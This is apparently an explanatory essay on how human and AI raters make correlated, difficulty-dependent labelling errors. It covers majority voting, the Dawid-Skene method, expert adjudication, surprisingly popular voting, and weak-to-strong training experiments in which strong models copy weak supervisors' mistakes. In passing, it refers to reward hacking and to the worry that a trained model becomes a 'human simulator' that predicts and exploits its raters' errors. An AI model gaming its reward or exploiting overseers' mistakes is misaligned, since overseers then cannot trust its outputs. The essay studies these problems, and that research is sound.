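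Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found a larger contrast in text. They used 1,827 tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labelled each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with either random errors or real mistakes from the crowd workers, and trained a language model on each version. With random errors, including those whose rates varied by class, accuracy on the expert labels stayed high. With human errors, it fell linearly as the share of errors rose. But for the more difficult kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise when measured on test labels that contained the same sort of errors. The same problem occurs in set B, where the worse model agrees with more of the raters' labels.

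Chong and colleagues attribute the difference to the text itself. Human mistakes tend to occur with particular wordings, so the model can learn to predict the mistakes from those wordings. Human mistakes were also harder to find after training, because the trained model assigned random errors very low probabilities but rated many human errors as probable as correct labels.

Neither experiment measures how much of the error comes from the item and how much from the rater. Chew and colleagues estimated this for the 500 sentence pairs in their reanalysis, counting every label that differed from the annotators' consensus as an error. The log-odds of an error (the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error) had a standard deviation of 0.74 between sentence pairs, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling occasions.

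An average annotator had about an 18% chance of making an error on an average pair. That chance would rise to about 23% with an annotator one standard deviation worse than average, or to about 32% with a pair one standard deviation harder than average. With a pair two standard deviations harder, it would be about 49%.

Ambiguity seemed to explain most of the difference between pairs. Ambiguous pairs had about a 35% chance of getting a wrong label, compared with about 6% for other pairs. Chew and colleagues describe ambiguous pairs as roughly nine times as likely to get a wrong label, but nine is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the probabilities is about six. They also identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, so some association was bound to appear. Features that can be measured from the text before annotation, such as sentence length and the number of shared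 words, predicted almost nothing.

A more serious limitation is that the consensus defines the correct answer. If most annotators got a pair wrong, the method would count their answer as correct and the dissenter's as an error. It can show that error rates vary between items, but it cannot identify items whose error rate exceeds one half.

### A machine that rejects correct answers to hard problems

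Errors also depend on difficulty when the rater is a model. A reference-free verifier is a language model that judges, without an answer key, whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in this role on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same models also produced the solutions. Every problem had a known answer, and the paper measured a problem's difficulty as the share of the models' attempts that failed to solve it.

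The verifiers rejected correct solutions more often as the problems got harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, reports that the verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to the verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare the result with the proposed solution. When their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. Another language model counted these cases, so the figure is also subject to rater error.

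A rejection rate of 49.0% is almost exactly at the threshold, but it is an average over many problems. The rate almost certainly varies within the hardest quarter, so the verifier probably rejects most correct answers to some problems and accepts most correct answers to others. Collecting more verdicts would hurt with the first group and help with the second. A better verifier did not help much either. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with correct and wrong solutions weighted equally, and on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language it was below the 50% expected from guessing.

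The error rate on wrong solutions depended on which model had written them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model from Meta, but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model tends to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and later verifiers may do better on the same problems. But if difficulty is relative to the verifier's own ability, the pattern should reappear on harder problems.

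### Hard comparisons in preference data

Raters usually judge chatbot answers by comparing them. A question's difficulty can distort what a reward model learns from these comparisons, even when most raters pick the better answer.

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a preference probability. Lambert explains that it gives each answer a positive strength and treats raters' choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. With strengths of 9 and 1, raters prefer the first answer 90% of the time. A reward model's score is the logarithm of the strength, so the two scores here differ by about 2.2.

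Now suppose raters prefer the better answer only 75% of the time. The fitted strengths are then 3 to 1, and the score difference is 1.1. The answers may be closer in quality, or they may be as far apart as before but harder to judge. The formula has no term for difficulty, so it treats both cases as a smaller difference in quality.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same numbers to describe simulated raters. Doubling their noisiness is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, and it lowers their accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%. In a small simulated environment, the paper's method for correcting a faulty reward function worked with raters 10% noisier than usual but did worse when the noise doubled.

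If every difference in score between answers shrank by the same factor, their ranking would not change. The ranking can change when some differences shrink on hard questions and others do not. Suppose that being correct is worth 2.2 points on an easy question but only 1.1 on a hard one, because raters are confused, while a confident tone is worth 1.5 points on both, because raters can recognise it whether or not they follow the argument. On the easy question, a correct but hesitant answer beats a wrong but confident one by 0.7 points. On the hard question it loses by 0.4, and raters would choose the wrong answer about 60% of the time. They still favour correctness on the hard question, but too weakly to outweigh their preference for confidence.

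How much this matters depends on why raters are inconsistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two answers have similar scores, because people find close comparisons difficult. The Bradley–Terry reading is right for such annotators, and they mostly make mistakes on pairs where the choice makes little difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise by drawing 300,000 preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that the noise takes more samples to average out. This result is reassuring about close comparisons, but it is little evidence about pairs in which one proof is valid, the other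 is worthless, and the raters can't tell which is which.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one scale for all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck matters more in poker, so a much better poker player may win no more often than a slightly better chess player, and one system would rate the two advantages as equal. The paper also points out that chess has far fewer players than games, so each player's rating is based on many results. In preference data, the number of answers is comparable to the number of comparisons. Most pairs therefore get too few ratings to show whether raters would disagree, and even repeated ratings would not distinguish answers that are close in quality from answers that confuse raters without an outside measure of quality.

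## Errors that many raters share

Having several people label the same item and keeping the majority answer reduces independent mistakes but not shared ones, and it can even make shared mistakes more common in the final labels.

### What a majority vote can fix

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states it as follows: if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

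Set A meets both conditions. A vote among raters follows the same arithmetic as the earlier vote among similar questions, so five raters cut the error rate from 18% to 4.4% on set A but only to 16.8% on set B. With nine raters, the error rate falls to 1.2% on set A but returns to 18.0% on set B, no better than with one rater. Adding more raters pushes set B's error rate towards 20%.

The raters in set B don't copy from one another, and their mistakes are independent once we know whether a question is easy or hard. If we don't know the difficulty, their mistakes are correlated. When one rater gets a question wrong, it is probably a hard one, so the chance that a second rater also gets it wrong rises from 18% to 56%.

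### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Score each rater's error as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error across items, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The sum of k raters' errors has variance kσ² from the raters individually, plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

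More raters shrink the second term in the brackets but leave the first alone. Since k independent raters would give a variance of σ²/k, a correlated panel has the same variance as a smaller independent one, of size

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

However large the panel, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

For set B, σ² is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. Two raters both get a question wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.70² = 10%. Independent raters would both be wrong 0.18² = 3.2% of the time. The difference, 0.068, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.148 gives ρ ≈ 0.46. Nine raters are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above 2.2.

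### Panels of AI judges

Language models now do much of the rating, and developers often use several in the hope that they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, a figure that comes from Kohli. In Kohli's study, nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted any departure from the majority label as an error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

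The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right on about 94%. All nine real models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. How much people disagreed about an item explained only about 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, so the models' shared errors seem to come mostly from something other than what makes people disagree.

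Some of these errors are debatable, because models that share a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence pair are all counted as wrong. But Kohli found almost the same effective number, 1.99, on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of preference judgments with fixed correct choices. Using models from different developers hardly helped, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

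Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on the second version of RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for much of that correlation. Where the key is wrong, every judge who answers correctly appears mistaken. If the key is wrong on 5% of comparisons and the judges err independently on 4%, they would appear to be 91.4% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.51. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because language models had supplied some of its correct answers, so this is a real possibility here. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random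 and found that the correlation barely changed. However, they report this check for ten much weaker models, whose own errors are so common that a few more in the key make little difference. They also say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause of the correlation.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The same warning applies to Set C, where raters miss 5% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones. Its ρ is about 0.23, so no panel is worth more than 4.4 independent raters. Yet the majority of a large enough panel gets every question right, because fewer than half the votes are wrong even on the hard questions.

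### Agreement and accuracy

A project without an answer key can still measure how often its raters agree. Two raters agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. In set A that happens on 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of questions. Agreement is higher in set B, where voting fails, at 84% overall (90.5% on the easy questions and 58% on the hard ones).

Projects usually report agreement as Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

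κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.41 for set A and 0.68 for set B. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) describes the custom in computational linguistics, where a κ of 0.8 supposedly guarantees good data, 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable, and anything lower is suspect. By that rule, a project would keep set B and discard set A.

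A better measure of agreement wouldn't solve the problem, because we can't determine the error rates from noisy labels alone. If the true answer to every hard question in set B were the opposite of what we assumed, any statistic that uses only the labels would have the same value.

Requiring more raters to agree does help when their errors are independent. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume that raters always agree on easy items and guess at random, independently of each other, on hard ones. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items, κ is 0.8, but about 100 of those agreements are probably luck, and plausibly as many as 125. If five raters all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, κ may be only about 0.64, but luck probably accounts for no more than 5% of the agreed items, because five random guesses rarely all match.

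Shared errors undermine this safeguard. Five raters unanimously give the wrong answer on 17% of the hard questions in set B and the right answer on 0.2%. About 5% of all unanimous labels in set B are wrong, compared with 0.05% in set A.

Patterned errors also distort the score of a model trained on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial items with known true labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items with the corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, as expected with random errors in the test labels.

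The result reversed when the coder overused one of the five labels. The network learned this habit as readily as the real pattern. When the habit was strong enough, the network scored higher against the coder's labels than against the true ones, so an ordinary test would have overstated its accuracy. With a very strong relationship between the items' features and their true labels, this happened only when κ was below about 0.55. With moderate or strong relationships, it happened at values of κ that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

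Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two coders' labels are related on only the items where they disagree. If one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both kinds correctly, the test should find a relation. But it can't detect a habit that both coders have, since they agree on the items the habit affects.

### Inferring accuracy without an answer key

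A vote could give more weight to accurate raters if someone knew who they were. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from the labels alone. They were working on patient records, where nobody may know the true answer to a question. *DAiSEE* (2016), a paper that used the method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, sets out the steps:

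1. Use the raters' labels to guess the true label of each item.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often she makes each kind of error.
3. Guess the true labels again, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates are good enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

In step 3, one good rater can outweigh two mediocre ones. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, an answer from a rater who is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being correct. The same answer from two raters who are each right 70% of the time has odds of only 5.4 to 1.

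It may seem odd that labels alone can show who is accurate. Three raters and yes/no questions are enough to see how it works. Suppose each rater errs equally often on true yeses and true noes. If two raters have error rates e₁ and e₂ and err independently, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. The first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which equals (1 − 2e₁)², where e₁ is the first rater's error rate. If she is better than chance, her error rate is 10%. The same steps give 20% for the second rater and 30% for the third.

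The calculation works only if the raters' errors are independent given the true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. Under this assumption, the probability of a set of recorded labels, given the true label, is the product of the probabilities of each rater's label.

In set B the assumption fails. Every pair of raters agrees on 84% of questions, so with three raters the calculation gives each an error rate of about 9%, half the real rate. All the raters appear equally accurate, so the method weights them equally and returns the majority answer.

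If one rater who is right about everything joins a large pool of set B raters, she will disagree with the majority on every hard question, so the method will estimate her error rate at 20%. The other raters agree with the majority on 90% of all questions, so the method will estimate their error rate at 10% and rank her as the worst rater in the pool.

Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method reached 70.7% accuracy with the nine AI judges, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. The method's best result across four datasets was an improvement from 88.7% to 89.5%, where independent judges would have reached about 96%.

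### Harsh raters are easier to correct

Some systematic errors do show up in the labels, because raters differ in how strongly they make them. Severity is the standard example. The rater-effect model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted to ratings of news summaries has this form for each pair of neighbouring scores:

log-odds of the higher score = quality of the summary − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − height of that step on her scale.

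The step heights can differ between raters, so the model can also allow for someone who avoids the ends of the scale.

Estimating severity separately from quality requires overlap between raters. If one group of raters scored only summaries that nobody else scored, a low score could mean a harsh rater or a poor summary. In the data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used, many summaries had only one rater, but 371 had at least two, and different raters had often scored summaries of the same article. This overlap was enough to link the raters.

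The model can't detect severity that the whole pool shares. If every rater's severity and every summary's quality increased by one point, the formula would predict the same scores, so the model measures only how harsh a rater is compared with her colleagues. If every rater wrongly believes that a summary contains a factual error, the model will give that summary a low quality estimate.

### Expert adjudication

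Finding a shared error requires information beyond the votes. Experts can sometimes supply it by looking again and explaining their reasons. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much this changes the grades. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

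The discussion changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, raising 97 grades and lowering 16. The specialists had tended to miss the same signs of disease, so most corrections were upwards, even though most of the eyes were healthy and a healthy eye can only be graded too high. By the final consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease, and the majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 11.9%. Individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%, so voting reduced the error but left much of it.

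The study also recorded why errors occurred. Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and one of the retina specialists reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of these cases, the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. Another 20% were caused by artefacts, typically marks from dust or the camera lens that look like disease. The same artefact appears on many photographs, so it causes the same mistake repeatedly, and a network could learn to make that mistake.

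Better reference grades also revealed a larger benefit from training the researchers' networks on higher-resolution images. When majority grades served as the answer key, higher resolution seemed to improve detection of mild or worse disease only slightly. Against the adjudicated grades, it raised the network's score from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every diseased eye is ranked above every healthy one.

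Adjudication is slow and expensive. Krause and colleagues had more than 1.6 million training photographs and adjudicated a separate set of 3,737, which they used to choose the network's settings.

The three specialists didn't reopen photographs on which they had all agreed from the start, so an error that all three made would have survived. No outside measurement confirmed their consensus, and although discussion can correct mistakes, it can also spread a confident colleague's mistake to the others. All three also worked from the same flat photographs. Krause and colleagues note that properly diagnosing diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina generally takes three-dimensional images, so even a perfect discussion of the photographs might reach the wrong answer on that question.

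### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority of raters knows the right answer and also knows that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to use what the minority knows about the majority. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others would agree with them. Most people said "yes", although the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because the two sides were about equally sure. But people who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, while people who said "no" expected to be outnumbered. The method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is "no".

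Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but are unsure which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, below the predictions, which indicates that Philadelphia is not the capital. If people reason this way and there are enough of them, the rule always picks the answer that the available evidence best supports. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can do this.

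On 490 items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The items also included diagnoses of skin lesions and price estimates for artworks. Art professionals tended to guess low, because they knew that expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

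How well the rule works depends on how raters predict others will answer. On a hard question in set B, 70% of raters give the wrong answer. If those raters expect 90% of people to agree with them, and the other 30% expect 75% of people to be wrong, the average prediction for the wrong answer is 85.5%. The actual vote is lower, so the rule picks the right answer. If raters can only guess that opinion will split evenly, the wrong answer gets more votes than predicted, and the rule picks it, as a majority vote would. Something like this may have limited the gains on general knowledge, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies. The rule also can't recover the right answer if no rater has the relevant evidence.

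It is also unclear how many raters the method needs. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) calls this question unexplored even for the basic version of the rule.

The method has been less useful with AI raters so far. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied it to a group of language models and found it no better than a majority vote. The paper's explanation is that language models are more capable than typical human respondents, so the biases that the rule exploits are weaker. This is hard to reconcile with the correlated errors that Kohli found, although the tasks were different. The result may also reflect how the paper measured what each model expected the others to answer. It calculated these expectations from the statistical relation between the models' answers, whereas Prelec and colleagues asked people directly. A person who remembers Harrisburg can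 also predict that most people will say Philadelphia, but the models were not asked for such predictions.

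## Which rater errors a model learns to reproduce

A mistake that most raters share will be common in the training labels, but a model learns to repeat it on new questions only if it can predict where the mistake will occur. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. An imitable error is a supervisor's mistake that a given student can predict from the input.

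### Why imitability depends on the student

Suppose a labelling program has a bug. It uses a secret code to turn the text of each question into a number between 0 and 1, and it records the wrong answer whenever the number is below 0.18. These errors are deterministic, since the same question always gets the same label, but a good code turns even nearly identical questions into unrelated numbers. A student that can't crack the code can't tell these labels from those in set A, where every label has an 18% chance of being wrong. With enough data, it will answer new questions almost perfectly and disagree with 18% of the program's labels. A student that also receives the number can predict every error. If it fits the labels perfectly, it will always agree with the program and be right only 82% of the time.

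Set B shows the reverse. Raters mislabel 5% of its easy questions and 70% of its hard ones, and a student that can tell the two apart ends up wrong on all the hard questions. If the student can't tell them apart, but a single rule gives the right answer to both, the correct rule disagrees with 18% of all labels and the opposite rule disagrees with 82%. The student therefore learns the correct rule and applies it to the hard questions too, even though most of their labels contradict it. This holds until hard questions make up about 69% of the set, where the average error rate reaches one half.

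The one-half threshold therefore applies to the average error rate across all questions the student answers by the same rule. A student can benefit from not distinguishing hard questions from easy ones, provided it can still learn a rule that works on the hard ones.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The best-known experiments on this problem come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak language model in place of human raters. They trained the weak model on true labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels, which is weak-to-strong training. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the true labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

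PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labelled 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and the stronger network's accuracy with true labels, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.42. A network that copied AlexNet exactly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0.

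The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. On 22 yes/no language datasets, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size. The students improved least at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, where PGR was usually about 0.1. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to how developers use human ratings.

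Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student can beat its supervisor because pretraining has already given it much of what it needs, so the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. But training still rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. They expect that, with unlimited data, the student would imitate the supervisor perfectly.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes, since agreement on correct answers can account for only 70 of the 80 points. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Some of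 the extra agreement may be coincidence, because both models can independently make the same mistake on a difficult question.

Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It could not have been memorising labels through repetition, so it was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

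On the language datasets, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping at the point of highest agreement with held-out weak labels raised it by only about a third as much. The held-out labels contained the same predictable errors as the training labels, so agreement with them was a poor guide to when to stop.

Although the students' own answers still included copied mistakes, fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to extract from their internal activations. Burns and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a student's activations using true labels. Its accuracy averaged 72% on the original pretrained model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on true labels.

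### Equal accuracy, different errors

These results don't show how much the kind of error matters, because a student can predict some of a weak model's errors but not others. Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds in an appendix.

They took a set of science questions and used a mid-sized language model to turn each question into a long list of numerical features. The supervisors were linear classifiers that could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000 for the student. They then compared three kinds of label:

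- With the supervisor's own labels, whose errors were perfectly imitable, the student improved little on the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- With true labels that the researchers had flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, to which the researchers added random flips, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

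We would expect the last result if the student removes random errors and keeps imitable ones. For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and someone then flips 10% of its labels at random. The labels are then 74% accurate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but a student that removed the flips and copied everything else would be right 80% of the time. Checking the labels against an answer key would measure only the 74%.

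In another experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For the others, they started from the true labels and flipped those of

- randomly chosen items
- the longest items
- the shortest items
- the items on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the items which that model answered correctly with the most confidence.

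They meant these sets to cover pure noise, biases that are easy or hard to learn, and errors chosen by an adversary. PGR varied widely between them. With random errors, the students often kept improving throughout training, while with a weak model's errors they often improved for a while and then began to learn the mistakes. They learned the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest items, presumably because length is so easy to detect.

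In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed only the input. They added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The student could now match every label by repeating that answer, so all the supervisor's errors were easy to imitate. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, meaning that the student gained almost nothing over its supervisor, even though its pretrained knowledge was the same as before.

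This arrangement is artificial, but milder versions could easily arise by accident. For example, if a rater tends to approve answers that mention a famous source, a student that sees the whole answer can learn that habit.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to prevent copying by adding a term to the training loss that strengthens the student's own opinion. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes/no question, it amounts to replacing the supervisor's label with a mixture,

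target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of yes + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight α rises from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by learning the task from the supervisor. The full value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 20% while the student leans towards yes. Ordinary training would push the student towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%, so training makes the student more confident in its own answer. Even if the supervisor gave yes a probability of 0%, the target would be 75%.

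This could easily lead a student to answer yes to everything. The method therefore splits each batch in half by the probability the student assigns to yes, counting the higher half as yes and the lower half as no. This works because the datasets had about as many yes answers as no answers. Burns and colleagues say that the balancing step is practical only when there are few possible labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, a student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and helped little or not at all on some datasets. When the supervisor's answer appeared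 in the question, the method raised average PGR only to about 0.05, and results varied greatly between tasks.

Adding random noise to the weak labels did not help in the end, although it made the students slower to copy their supervisors. This fits the theory, because if a supervisor always mislabels a certain kind of question, flipping 10% of the labels at random still leaves 90% of the labels on those questions wrong.

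Other methods helped on particular tasks. Burns and colleagues had the weak model train a slightly stronger one, which then labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR on chess, especially for large students, but made little difference on the language datasets and none on the preference data. On the preference data, first training the student on the conversations themselves, without labels showing which answers people had preferred, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

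### Larger students and human mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently shared fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even without early stopping. This is surprising because larger students can represent more complicated patterns of error, which might lead them to copy more. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of a smaller pretrained model may be hard for a larger one to fit, at least from limited data.

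The finding is weaker than it sounds, because larger students may share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes simply because they know more. In a yes/no task, disagreeing with a wrong label means giving the right answer. Chess puzzles offer a partial check because a student can disagree with the supervisor's wrong move and still choose another wrong one. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor there too, but their performance gap recovered (PGR) fell, meaning they closed a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and their own ceiling.

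Burns and colleagues also warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a weak model. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, including its misconceptions, so they get far more practice at predicting people than at predicting a particular small model. A future model could therefore easily predict its raters' errors. The argument that training may produce a human simulator starts from the same possibility. If so, experiments with weak models make the problem look easier than it is.

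Some evidence supports the warning. On the tweets that Chong and colleagues studied, a pretrained language model learned human labelling mistakes much more readily than artificial ones. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) corrected wrong labels in the test sets of well-known image collections. They found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. On the corrected images, small networks could outperform large ones that had scored better against the original labels.

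This is the reverse of what Burns and colleagues found, but the experiments differed. The image networks were trained on large collections with human labels, and the mistakes in those labels probably resembled the mistakes in the test labels. The language models had already learned a great deal before training on weak labels, and that training was brief. Northcutt and colleagues also compared networks on images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, which are not representative of all images. Together, the two studies suggest that size can help or hurt, depending on whether a larger model gains more knowledge of the task or more ability to predict the errors.

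Fine-tuning on erroneous human labels can make language models perform worse than their base versions, according to a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues cited in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites the study as evidence that models imitate mistakes a human would make. Because the paper mentions the result only in passing, it shows that such damage can happen but not how often or how badly.

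Burns and colleagues saw something similar with a weak model as the supervisor. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can hide this kind of loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 30%, the student scores 50% before fine-tuning, and the ceiling is 70%. If fine-tuning on weak labels lowers the student's score to 40%, PGR is 0.25, even though the student has lost 10 points.

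### Which errors a student inherits

Later theory has tried to work out exactly which part of a supervisor's error passes to the student. The answer is clearest for linear models that minimise squared error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that put adjustable weights on a fixed set of features. Such a student can represent only some patterns. If it fits an unlimited number of labels by ordinary least squares, it inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Therefore

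supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor,

where the floor is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because its features can't fully represent the right answers. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than the floor.

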